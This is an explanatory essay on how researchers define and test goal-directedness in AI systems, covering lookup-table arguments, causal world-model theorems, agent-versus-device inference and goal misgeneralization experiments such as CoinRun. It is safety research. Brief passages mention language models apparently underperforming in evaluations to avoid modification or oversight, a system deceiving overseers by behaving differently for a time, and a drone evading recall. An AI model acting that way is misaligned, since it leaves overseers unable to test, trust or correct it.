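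An oracle need not perform well. The mouse that always steps right is an oracle that gives the same policy for every intervention, although Kenton and colleagues would not call it an agent. It is harder to be what Friedl and colleagues call "robustly capable", which means having an optimal policy under every intervention. Optimality is always relative to a utility function, so the mouse that wants the right-hand square can also be robustly capable.

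They illustrate this with their weather system. After training, it learns that the wind gauge has jammed and now always reports no wind. If its utility depends on the real weather, a robustly capable system stops repeating the report when someone asks about the wind, and answers from how windy the place usually is or from the other measurements. If its utility depended only on matching the report, it would keep answering "no wind", which would also be optimal.

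The idealization suits their aim of proving that training can produce a system with the wrong goal even if it behaves perfectly in training. They assume that the system is robustly capable, which rules out capability failures, so any bad behaviour after a shift must come from its goal. But this assumption leaves out most of the difficulty of testing a real system, which is telling whether bad behaviour comes from a wrong goal or a capability failure.

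The oracle receives the intervention as an input. A real weather system would see only a series of reports of no wind, which could also mean calm weather. Suppose one hour in five is calm, independently of the others, and the chance that the gauge had jammed before the first report is one in a thousand. After one report of no wind, the chance of a jam is about 0.5 per cent. After three it is about 11 per cent, and after five about 76 per cent. Before the fifth report, even a perfect reasoner would think the gauge was probably working, and an observer could wrongly conclude from its answers that its only goal was to match the report. In reality calm hours come in runs, so the system would need more reports to conclude that the gauge had jammed.

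The oracle also has no computational limits. Friedl and colleagues assume that agents act optimally on their beliefs about the world, so an agent can fail only if its beliefs are wrong. But a weak chess player can know all the rules and still lose. By this definition, such a player is not robustly capable of winning at chess, and neither is any program that an opponent could beat with better play from some reachable position.

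Other agents make it harder to determine what an intervention changes. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for one piece of cheese. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Moving the cheese also changes the rival's behaviour, so the first mouse's best response depends on how the rival adapts, which depends on what the rival expects the first mouse to do. Kenton and colleagues solve such cases by assuming that the agents play an equilibrium, in which none could do better by changing only its own policy. But the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and a real rival may not play the equilibrium.

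## What passing the test shows about a system's inner workings

In principle, one could write out a policy oracle as an enormous list. The best-known objection to defining goals by behaviour is based on such lists.

1. A table with an entry for every situation could respond in each one exactly as a goal-directed system would, so it would pass any test of behaviour.
2. A table that only looks up answers has no goal.
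3. So passing a test of behaviour is not the same as having a goal.

The philosopher Ned Block used a similar lookup table in 1981 to argue against behavioural tests of intelligence. The argument is valid, so anyone who defines goals by consistent pursuit must reject a premise or settle for the weaker claim that consistent pursuit is evidence of a goal.

### The size of the table

The first premise seems harmless because the table for noughts and crosses is small. Only 5,478 board positions can arise in play, and the game is over in 958 of them, so the table needs 4,520 entries. At four bits each, the moves fit into about two kilobytes.

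That table passes only under the ordinary rules. If the family of shifts also includes boards with squares painted out, each square can be blank, a cross, a nought or painted, and the number of arrangements rises from 3⁹ to 4⁹. Including reversed rules doubles the number of entries, since the table must then hold a second answer for every board. Each independent change multiplies the size of the table, and a slightly larger board increases it far more. The counts in the table below include arrangements that could not arise in play.

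| Board | Arrangements without painted squares | Arrangements with painted squares | Storage for one move per arrangement, with painted squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 19,683 | 262,144 | 131 kilobytes |
| 4 by 4 | 43 million | 4.3 billion | 2.1 gigabytes |
| 5 by 5 | 847 billion | 1.1 quadrillion | 704 terabytes |
| 6 by 6 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 3.5 billion terabytes |

The minimax program would be about the same length for all four boards. Searching the largest board would take too long for either player to play perfectly in practice, but the program would still exist.

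This difference in growth gives a way to rule out a lookup table without looking inside the system. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* considers a box that turns strings of symbols into other strings, where the tester knows only the length of the program inside. A pure lookup table has to store a code for every input it has answered correctly and for every output it gave. If these inputs and outputs are M different strings in total, the codes take up at least M × log₂ M bits. A program one million bits long therefore can't be such a table if it correctly answers about 31,400 different inputs, each with a different output.

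The bound is weaker for games, where many positions share the same few answers. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that a program might process its input before looking up the result. For example, a noughts-and-crosses program could rotate or reflect every board into a standard orientation before consulting its table, which would reduce the 5,478 positions to 765. The essay's author accepts that the bound does not rule out such programs, but replies that they have captured something about the problem. Here, the first step depends on the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change who wins.

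Another commenter doubted that the distinction matters if the box always gives the right answer. The author replied that it matters once there are more possible inputs than a table could hold, because a finite table must then get some of them wrong, while a program that computes the answer need not. A language model, for instance, can receive far more possible sentences than it could store. So the first premise is true of an imaginary table, but a real system that passes under a rich enough family of shifts cannot be only a table.

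### Whether the table has a goal

One reply to the second premise is that the goal lies in whatever built the table. If someone filled each of the 4,520 entries with one of the nine squares at random, the chance that every entry would even be a legal move is less than one in 10¹⁹⁰⁰. Anyone who finds a perfect table can therefore be sure that some process selected its entries, such as a run of the minimax program.

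Some AI safety researchers conjecture that, in general, if a program behaves like an agent, then something with the structure of an agent exists in the program, in its history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. That structure is roughly a model of the world, a goal, and a search for actions that lead to the goal. The last possibility covers a lookup table that someone found by generating every possible table and picking out a good one. Nobody can prove the conjecture until its terms have precise definitions.

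But the builder's goal need not match the goal the table appears to pursue. Someone who wants young children to enjoy the game might use minimax to fill a table with the worst moves. The table would then lose consistently, although nobody involved in making it wanted to lose for its own sake. The builder's goal explains why the table plays as it does, but someone dealing with the finished table still needs to know what it will do.

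Dennett's view suggests that the perfect table does have a goal. The short description "it plays to win" predicts thousands of its entries, except where several moves are equally good. No such description would compress a table of random moves. In that sense, the goal is a real regularity in the perfect table. The idea that a list can have a goal sounds absurd, but that intuition comes from lists small enough to print, since nobody has experience of one that handles every situation.

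The remaining option is to accept the whole argument and treat passing the test as evidence, whose strength depends on what else could have passed. Passing on four ordinary games of noughts and crosses is weak evidence because a two-kilobyte lookup table could pass too. A small program's success on thousands of unfamiliar boards is much stronger.

### An argument about anger

adamShimi, who proposed the measure called focus, originally held that a table and a thinking player are equally goal-directed if they always act alike. His argument was that people ask whether a system is goal-directed in order to predict whether it will be safe and whether it will do useful work as well as its competitors. Both depend only on what the system does, so goal-directedness should too. By behaviour he meant what a system would do in every possible situation, which nobody could observe. He therefore expected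 researchers to inspect a system's code, but as a way of finding out how it would behave.

The researcher John Wentworth objected that this does not follow. A doctor might use the presence of an infection to predict a thermometer reading. The reading depends only on the patient's temperature, but temperature doesn't define infection, which is one of its causes. Wentworth held that goals are likewise among the causes of behaviour. He added that alignment aims to build AI that does what people want, so the concept of a goal has to make sense of human wants. It is much less clear that behaviour defines those.

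Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, compared goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps predict whether they are safe to be around, but of two equally angry people, one may be safer because they are tired and go to bed. A behavioural definition of anger would also have trouble with people who only fantasize about punching someone and people who pretend to be angry. adamShimi answered that if the pretence matched real anger in every situation, the difference would not matter to someone who only wanted to know whether a punch was coming.

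Ngo thought this case was too remote to be a guide. He doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that behaved identically everywhere but did not think in basically the same way, except by using an infinite table. He compared appealing to such a table to telling a rocket engineer that engines and door handles have the same length at the speed of light. His best example was AlphaGo, whose value network, the part that estimates who is winning, plays Go very well even without the full program's search through possible games. An observer would struggle to tell from their moves that the network and the full program work differently, but knowing this helps to predict what they will do in positions nobody has seen.

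adamShimi conceded most of this, including that his original argument probably failed. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he disowns the view that one should avoid ascribing thoughts to a system, and the view that only behaviour is useful for checking whether it has a goal. He keeps the claim that people worry about goal-directed systems because of a range of behaviours, and that it would help to know exactly what that range is. Any definition in terms of structure would also have to imply that the system behaves in certain ways. He says he would be wrong if nobody could describe the range precisely, but has seen no convincing argument that this is impossible.

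Wentworth's objection seems decisive against the original argument. But it doesn't refute the revised claim, because a structural definition that implied nothing about behaviour in new situations wouldn't help predict whether a robot will resist being switched off. A commenter on the later post asked about a system that deceives people by temporarily behaving differently. adamShimi replied that the system would eventually have to pursue its goal to achieve it. That is true, but it is little help to someone who has to test the system before then.

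### What a robust agent must have learned

Ngo's view suggests that behaviour across enough situations constrains what is inside a system. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which people often take to show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem shows much less, and that the "model" may be trivial. A controller that always takes the same action, like the mouse that always goes right, can satisfy the theorem.

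Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about the agent described earlier, which knows which shift has occurred and makes a single decision that doesn't affect the parts of the environment its utility depends on. Its regret is at most δ under every intervention they allow and every random mixture of those interventions, and no single policy is best under all of them. They also assume that a causal model describes the environment, that each variable in the model has finitely many values, and that the model includes every common cause of its variables. Finally, they assume that whoever studies the agent knows its utility function and which variables exist.

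If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the causal model of everything that affects the utility, including which variables influence which and with what probabilities. If δ is small, they determine an approximate model, which may lack some weak influences and has errors that grow in proportion to δ. This holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions require exact coincidences in the probabilities or utilities. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with the causal model can work out the best policy under any of these shifts.

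Assuming the agent is told about the shift makes the result more general. An agent that copes without being told could do just as well if told, by ignoring the information, so it must also have learned the model.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a machine with a lamp above it drops cheese at one end of a corridor. The cheese lands on the left 70 per cent of the time when the lamp is off and 10 per cent of the time when it is on. A mouse chooses an end and gets the cheese if the cheese landed there. The mouse always makes the best choice given what the experimenter has changed, but the experimenter does not know how the machine works.

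1. The experimenter turns the lamp off, and the mouse goes left.
2. The experimenter announces a mixture. With probability q the lamp will be off and the machine will run as usual, and otherwise the experimenter will put the cheese on the right by hand. The mouse goes left when q is 1 and right when q is 0, so it must switch somewhere in between.
3. Let p be the unknown chance that the machine drops the cheese on the left when the lamp is off. Under the mixture, the cheese is on the left with probability pq, so the mouse switches when pq = 1/2. The experimenter finds that this happens at q = 5/7 and calculates p = 1/(2q) = 0.7.
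4. With the lamp on, the mouse goes right, so the experimenter repeats the procedure but puts the cheese on the left by hand. The mouse now switches at q = 5/9, so the machine drops the cheese on the right 90 per cent of the time.
5. The cheese is on the left 70 per cent of the time in one case and 10 per cent in the other, so the lamp influences where it lands.

Observation alone would not have shown this, because the same pattern could arise if a sensor switched the lamp according to where the cheese landed. If the lamp is normally off half the time, the cheese is on the left 40 per cent of the time overall. A mouse that believed in the sensor would expect that figure to hold when someone else turned the lamp off, so it would go right and get the cheese 30 per cent of the time instead of 70. Low regret under this shift therefore requires knowing whether the lamp affects where the cheese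 lands or the reverse.

A mouse with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so the experimenter's estimate of p would lie between 0.67 and 0.74. With a regret of up to 0.01, the estimate would lie between 0.69 and 0.71. For larger environments, the proof starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works back through their causes one at a time.

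The assumption about shifts is very demanding because it covers every variable that matters. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer shifts must still have learned part of the model. They also expected the theorem to extend to agents that change their environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved such a result in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their example is a factory robot that moves around, uses tools and alters products.

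Their earlier short paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), sets out the method for an agent with zero regret. The method recovers everything relevant to the decision except the probabilities of the variables that the agent's action affects directly. The paper also assumes that the action affects the utility directly. This excludes the mouse on the icy floor, because its step matters only through where the mouse ends up. When several agents share an environment, one robust agent can be enough to recover the model, which can be used to work out the best policies for the others.

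### New goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues prove a related theorem for an agent that can pursue many goals in a fixed environment. The model they recover gives the probability P of each possible next state after each action. If the agent can achieve goals made up of n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in each probability is at most

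√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time and a δ of 0.2, this bound is 0.79 when n is 2, which is too large to be useful. It falls to 0.08 when n is 100 and to 0.008 when n is 10,000. For a transition that happens 1 per cent of the time, the bound when n is 100 is about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be good at long tasks without having learned about rare events.

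The proof relies on offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observing which it pursues. For example, a robot might have to push a door a hundred times and open it either at most 30 times or more than 30 times, with a different first move for each alternative. Its first move shows which alternative it treats as more likely. Repeating the choice with other numbers in place of 30 gives an estimate of how often the door opens.

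This theorem does not cover agents that pursue only goals for the next step. Such an agent's policy may be perfect without letting anyone recover any of the probabilities, because the agent only has to choose the action most likely to work. It does not have to estimate how likely that action is to work. So passing a test with only one-step tasks is no evidence of a world model in this sense.

Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. It became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The 2025 proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*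 (2026) extends the result beyond those conditions.

An agent needs more knowledge to handle changes in its situation than changes in its goal. If it knew how often each action leads to each combination of lamp and cheese, it could pursue any goal about them without knowing whether the lamp influences the cheese or the other way round. It would need to know the direction of influence only if someone might intervene on the lamp.

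### A world model without a goal

These theorems don't refute the lookup-table objection. A sufficiently detailed table that covered all the shifts would have low regret too, so the experimenter could recover a causal model from it by the same procedure. The model is in the table only in the sense that the entries determine it. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The term "world model" is loose enough to cover such cases. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have applied the term to systems such as video generators and learned simulators, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a world model.

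They also don't show that an agent represents a goal, because the experimenter supplies the goal at the start. The calculation p = 1/(2q) assumes that cheese is worth the same to the mouse at either end. If the mouse valued cheese on the left 1.2 times as much, it would switch at about q = 0.65, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the machine drops the cheese on the left 77 per cent of the time. The experimenter could discover the preference by placing all the cheese by hand with known odds, since the mouse would then start going left when the chance of cheese there reached 45 per cent instead of 50. But that also assumes that the mouse cares about where it finds the cheese, rather than something else.

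Richens and colleagues describe three problems, each of which involves finding one of a policy, a goal and a world model from the other two. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a policy and a world model. Their own theorem covers the third case, finding the world model from a policy and a goal.

We can't infer a system's goal from its having an excellent world model, because the same causal model can serve any utility function defined on its variables, as Richens and Everitt show in their converse result. Friedl and colleagues use this to show why it is hard to train a system to report its beliefs honestly. One system might give honest answers, while an equally capable one gives the answers that human evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training, both systems behave perfectly during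 training. Friedl and colleagues prove that no strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest system.

Researchers can look for a represented goal by changing something inside the system. Richens and Everitt describe a comparable experiment on a neural network that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello. When researchers altered the network's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when the new position was unlike any in training. To test for a goal, researchers could alter a candidate representation of the cheese's value and see whether the system's choices changed accordingly in many situations. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that store and maintain information about a goal from those that only appear to have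 one.

Xu and Rivera took another approach, training a classifier on the internal states of systems with and without goals. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this relies on having suitable examples and on the classifier generalizing from them to other systems. It also raises the question of how finely to describe a goal, because someone must decide beforehand which examples have which goal. If the classifier is supposed to explain the internal states, that decision has to be based on how the systems were trained or what they do.

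## Telling a different goal from a lost ability

Suppose someone moves the cheese to the left-hand end of the corridor and the mouse still walks to the right. It may have wanted the right-hand end all along, or it may want cheese but have lost its sense of smell, and so go where the cheese has always been. A trained system that fails after a shift may likewise have a different goal or have lost an ability. The difference affects how dangerous the failure is, because a system that keeps its abilities can do more harm than one that no longer does anything coherent.

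Engineers usually express robustness as a single number, the drop in a system's performance between familiar and unfamiliar situations. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, points out that this number combines two kinds of failure. In a new situation, a system may lose its abilities, or it may competently achieve something its designers did not want. Mikulik therefore proposes two axes: how well a system's capabilities carry over to new situations, and how well its objective does.

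If this is right, more robustness is not always better. A drone that gets lost and lands in a field is usually less dangerous than one that flies expertly to the wrong place and evades attempts to recall it. A reader commenting on *2-D Robustness* expects capability failures to go away as systems scale up and objective failures to get worse. But Mikulik concedes there was no obvious way to measure either kind of robustness.

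### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) supplies part of such a measurement. It compares two ways of describing a system: as a device that follows a rule mapping what it observes to what it does, or as an agent that does whatever best achieves some goal. Anything can fit either description to some degree, so the method calculates which one makes the observed behaviour more probable.

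1. List the possible devices and give each a prior probability. The weighted average of the probabilities they assign to the observed actions is the device mixture, M_d.
2. List the candidate goals and give each a prior probability. For each goal, work out the best actions, and assume that the system takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Average over all values of ε, because nobody knows how often the system slips up, and then over the goals. The result is the agent mixture, M_g.
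3. Assume beforehand that the system is equally likely to be an agent or a device. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is an agent is M_g / (M_g + M_d).

We can apply this to the mouse that walks from square 6 to square 11 after the cheese has moved to square 1. It can move left, move right or stay put. The square in front of it is empty at each of its five steps, so a device that reacts only to that square needs one rule for the whole walk. If every combination of probabilities for the three moves is equally likely beforehand, the chance of five steps to the right is 1/21, or 0.048.

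Stepping right is always the best move for an agent that wants to be on square 11, and the average of (1 − ε)⁵ is 1/6. But the mouse might want to be on any of eleven squares. If all of them are equally likely, the agent mixture is 0.020, and the probability that the mouse is an agent is 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.048), or about 0.30. If the mouse could only want one end of the corridor or the other, the agent mixture would be 0.086 and the probability would rise to 0.64. The mouse's behavior is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the observer's list of possible goals.

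The priors usually matter less when the behaviour is longer and more varied. Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a small grid with walls, where the candidate goals were four coloured balloons. Because the probabilities are tiny, they report negative logarithms. A smaller number means that a description predicts the behaviour better, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability. A system that ran in circles scored 18.0 as a device and 37.5 as an agent. One that went straight to a balloon scored 18.2 as a device and 11.3 as an agent. A system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, scoring 83.5 as a device and 72.0 as an agent, because even a roundabout route was hard to explain by simple reactions.

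Another system headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It scored 64.5 as a device. As an agent, it scored 92.1 if it had to keep one goal throughout and 30.3 if it could change goals. Whether it counted as an agent therefore depended on whether the observer allowed for a change of goal.

The priors also have to keep the device and agent descriptions from covering each other's systems. In theory, the devices could include every computer program, with a prior of 2^(−ℓ) for a program ℓ bits long. But some of those programs consist of a planner and a goal, so they imitate agents. If a planner took only 10 bits to write, the odds in favour of an agent could never exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, however long the system pursued its goal. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for the time they take to compute, which lowers the prior of devices that imitate a planner.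 Everything may then look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalized for the time planning takes. To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty on goals, such as 2^(−2ℓ) for a goal ℓ bits long.

The later measure by MacDermott and colleagues doesn't include fixed rules among its alternatives to a goal, so the mouse that always goes right can get the top score. Xu and Rivera note that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids.

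### Four walks in a grid

Langosco and colleagues used the method to separate wrong goals from lost abilities. They scripted four kinds of walk in a 20-by-20 grid instead of training systems. Every accessible square had the same prior probability of being the goal. A device could react only to the kind of square ahead in the direction of its last move.

In the training walk, the system takes the shortest path from a random start to a fixed goal square. In the wrong-goal walk, the goal moves, but the system still takes the shortest path to the old square. In the lost-ability walk, the system has memorized one path from one starting point. If it starts elsewhere, it moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the memorized path, which it then follows to the goal. In the robust walk, the system takes the shortest path to the goal wherever the goal is.

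| Walk | Negative log-probability as an agent | Negative log-probability as a device | Odds of agent to device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 3.6 million to 1 |
| Wrong goal | 14.1 | 30 | 8 million to 1 |
| Lost ability | 72 | 69 | 1 to 20 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 485 million to 1 |

The odds are e raised to the gap between the two scores. In training, the gap is 15.1, so the odds in favor of an agent are about 3.6 million to 1. For the lost ability, the gap is 3 in the other direction, so the probability of an agent is 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.05. Langosco and colleagues report 0.067, and the difference comes from rounding the scores to 72 and 69.

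The label "device" means little in the lost-ability case. Guessing uniformly among four options for each of the fifty moves gives a negative log-probability of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3. The device description therefore predicts the walk about as well as random guessing, and the agent description does slightly worse. The system still counts as a device because the method has no option for "neither".

The wrong-goal walk and the robust walk both look like the work of an agent, so the comparison alone cannot tell them apart. Their rewards differ, however, because only the robust walk reaches the real goal. The same calculation also gives a probability for each candidate goal, as in Baker and colleagues' study of the cartoon mouse. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in complex environments a useful prior over goals is hard to choose and the computation quickly becomes intractable, and that systems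 of several agents do not fit the framework naturally. Their four walks were also clear-cut by design, whereas a real system may keep some abilities after a shift and lose others.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as a system acting capably after a shift but appearing to optimize a different reward from the one it was trained on. Their formal definition requires that the system get little reward in the new situation and that its behaviour be, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture.

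Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by three conditions that don't refer to rewards, so the definition also covers systems trained in other ways.

1. In the new situation, the system is capable of achieving the intended goal. They say that a system is capable of a task if engineers can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with how long it would take to learn the task from scratch. Tuning could mean rewording the instructions or training on a small amount of extra data.
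2. The system's behaviour, without any tuning, does not achieve the intended goal.
3. The behaviour is consistent with some other goal, meaning that the system performs another task well. For their own examples they also require that this task not be trivial.

If the first condition fails, Shah and colleagues call the result a capability failure. They describe their definition of capability as provisional and hope someone will find a better one.

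The two definitions agree about the walk to the old goal square if a little extra training would teach the system to follow the goal when it moves. They disagree about a system that pursues the wrong goal but could not have pursued the right one. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a program studies Alice's past bookings and then books flights for her. It gives each flight a score, θ₁ × cost + θ₂ × stops + θ₃ × night, where the last term counts only if the journey includes a night flight. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the program learns 1, −5 and 2.

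Alice once chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 units over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. The three flights score −10, −12 and −13 under her own weights and 9, 1 and 3 under the program's, so the flight she took scores highest under both. But if she later has to choose between non-stop flights, the program will book expensive night flights. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization because an engineer could give the program Alice's goal by changing three numbers.

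Suppose Alice had been choosing flights for their legroom, which happened to be best on the flights she took. After the airlines refit their planes, the program still books expensive night flights. It pursues a goal competently but scores badly by Alice's standard, so it fits Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. By Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure, because no setting of the program's three weights can express a preference for legroom. Langosco and colleagues' introductory example may be another such case. They imagine an agent that has learned to fetch a coin from a fixed place. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent doesn't recognize it and navigates competently to the wrong position. Whether Shah and colleagues would call that a wrong goal depends on how quickly the agent could learn to recognize the coin.

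The definitions also disagree about the system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon. Suppose the balloon is the intended goal but the reward is available only for the first 50 steps. The system then gets no reward and still looks like an agent, so it meets both of Langosco and colleagues' formal conditions even though it pursues the intended goal. This seems to be an oversight, since their informal description requires a different goal, and a condition that the most probable goal is not the intended one would easily fix it. By Shah and colleagues' definition, the slow system has a capability failure unless a little tuning would speed it up.

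Some cases would count as goal misgeneralization only for Shah and colleagues. A system in the balloon grid that turned whenever it met a wall scored 20.1 as a device and 45.6 as an agent. If it had trained with a balloon that always lay beside a wall, and kept following the walls after the balloon moved to the middle of the room, Langosco and colleagues would have to say that it had no goal to misgeneralize. Shah and colleagues could say that its goal was to stay near walls, if that counts as a non-trivial task and tuning would quickly teach the system to find the balloon.

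Some failures may be neither the pursuit of a wrong goal nor a lack of capability. Shah and colleagues took an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order and turned its view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a capability failure. But if brief training with an upside-down view restored its performance, then by their definition it would have been capable of the task all along. Getting stuck is also not obviously the pursuit of a different goal.

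### Capability is inferred from behaviour too

In real cases, the two explanations are often hard to separate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) discusses a program for diagnosing skin cancer that had learned to associate rulers in the photographs with malignant tumours. One can say the program is good at detecting rulers, which is the wrong goal, or bad at detecting cancer. Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, told Hadshar's organization, AI Impacts, that researchers may describe such systems as having learned the wrong goal but cannot actually say they have learned a goal at all. She thinks a proper diagnosis would need better tools for looking inside systems.

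People infer capabilities from behaviour, just as they infer goals, which makes the two hard to tell apart. To find out whether the mouse that walked right can smell, an experimenter could give it water whenever it turns towards a scent. If the mouse ignores the scent, it may be unable to smell, or it may not be thirsty. Testing an animal's abilities requires assuming that it wants something, just as testing what it wants requires assuming that it is able to get it.

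A failure to tune a system is also hard to interpret, because the system may lack the ability, the engineers may have chosen a poor method, or the system may be holding back. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites work in which language models underperformed during evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight, though it describes the evidence for deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal. If a system did hold back, its bad behaviour would count as a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, and people tend to regard that as the less dangerous kind of failure.

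Successful tuning can also mislead researchers, because it can give a system a new ability as well as reveal one it already had. Suppose learning a task from scratch takes 10,000 practice runs. If a trained system needs 50, it almost certainly had the ability already, and if it needs 9,000, it probably did not. If it needs 2,000, its earlier training may have taught it only general skills, such as moving around a maze, that would speed up learning almost any task. Researchers could check this by tuning a system trained on an unrelated task in the same kind of maze. They would still need to decide how few runs count as evidence that a system already had the ability.

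Commenters on *2-D Robustness* note that if an observer assumes a planner is perfect when it actually makes mistakes, the observer will infer the wrong goal from its behaviour. By this reasoning, one could redescribe every capability failure as competent pursuit of a strange goal. One commenter replies that this goes too far, because people have evidence besides behaviour. For example, some robots search for a plan that maximizes a reward function engineers wrote by hand. If the search gets stuck on a bad plan in an unfamiliar setting, anyone who can read the reward function knows that the goal has not changed.

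Even when nobody wrote down a system's goals, repeated success is strong evidence of ability, whatever the system wanted when it succeeded, while failure is only weak evidence of inability. If the mouse finds its way to a mate by smell, it can smell, so a blocked nose no longer explains why it ignored the cheese. A lost ability should also affect every task that requires it, whereas a different goal matters only where the two goals require different behaviour. Several tests together can therefore support a conclusion about both goals and abilities that no single test could.

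This evidence is limited because success shows only the abilities that the system used. An agent that avoids every obstacle on its way to the wrong place has shown that it can navigate, but not that it can recognize the object its designers wanted it to fetch.

In systems that plan, the two kinds of failure can also share a cause. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studies agents that imagine a target situation and then try to reach it. Sometimes they pursue a target that they cannot reach or that cannot exist. Rejecting such a target takes capability, because the agent must know what it can do, and an agent that fails to reject it pursues the wrong thing. Zhao added a component that learns to reject unreachable targets, and argues that it reduces both capability failures and goal misgeneralization. The two axes are still useful, but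 a system's position on one may depend on its position on the other.

### Measuring capability first

One commenter on Mikulik's post suggests measuring a system's capability by how much training it takes to match its performance. The researcher would infer a reward function from the system's behaviour after the shift, train a new system until it does equally well on that reward, and count the training steps. Matching a system that moved at random would take almost none. This puts a number on Mikulik's capability axis, but it measures only the ability the system used to pursue its apparent goal, so a skilful system with an easy goal would look incapable.

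Everitt and colleagues reverse the order. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, they first estimate what a model can do and then calculate how much of that capability it uses for a goal that it has been told to pursue:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its capabilities − random score).

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. The researchers also record the model's errors in a separate task, where it only has to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate 10,000 attempts at the tower, each time adding errors drawn from that record to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of these towers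 is their estimate of what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully as it can.

Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 9 centimetres high. The tallest two-block tower is 17 centimetres, and a random pair averages 15.3. If the simulated towers average 16.8 centimetres and the model's own towers average 16.2, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15.3) / (16.8 − 15.3), or about 0.6. A less accurate model whose simulated towers averaged 16.2 centimetres would score 1 if its own towers also averaged 16.2.

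The same approach could help diagnose goal misgeneralization. Researchers could test separately whether an agent can recognize cheese in unfamiliar places and whether it can walk to any square they choose. If it can do both but goes to the old corner, a lost ability is an unlikely explanation.

But estimating capability brings back the circularity. Everitt and colleagues assume that a small subtask demands less goal-directedness than the full task, so a model comes closer to doing its best on the subtask. They argue that their results support this because most models used less of their measured ability in some larger tasks, and the length of the text they had to process didn't explain the decline. This is good evidence that the models left some ability unused, but it doesn't show that the subtasks revealed all of their ability, since a model that was equally careless in both tasks would score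 1.

A low score is more informative, but it also has more than one possible explanation. The model might not understand how to combine the subtasks, although Everitt and colleagues found in the logs that the models nearly always had the right idea. It might also be pursuing a different goal, since the score measures only pursuit of the goal in the instructions. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish quickly, and a model that aims for brevity has a reason not to measure a block ten times. One could tell a preference for brevity from a lack of effort by making the careful answer the shorter one, for example by letting the model request ten measurements with a single command.

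## Experiments in which trained agents pursue the wrong goal

Two papers from 2022 gave early evidence that a trained agent can keep its abilities after a distribution shift but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks to play simple video games from images of the screen, and Shah and colleagues collected examples of this failure from several kinds of system. Researchers have since looked inside one of the game-playing networks, tried to prevent the failure through training, and tested agents under hundreds of shifts instead of one.

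### A coin, some cheese and too many keys

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a few routes. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall, and then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

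An agent that ignored the coin would still sometimes run into it, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Even agents that had never seen the coin moved during training missed it less often than that. "Go right" describes their behaviour well, but they still seem somewhat drawn to the coin. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define what counts as low reward, which leaves a gap in the formal definition of goal misgeneralization. The invisible-coin comparison gives at least an informal standard for this game.

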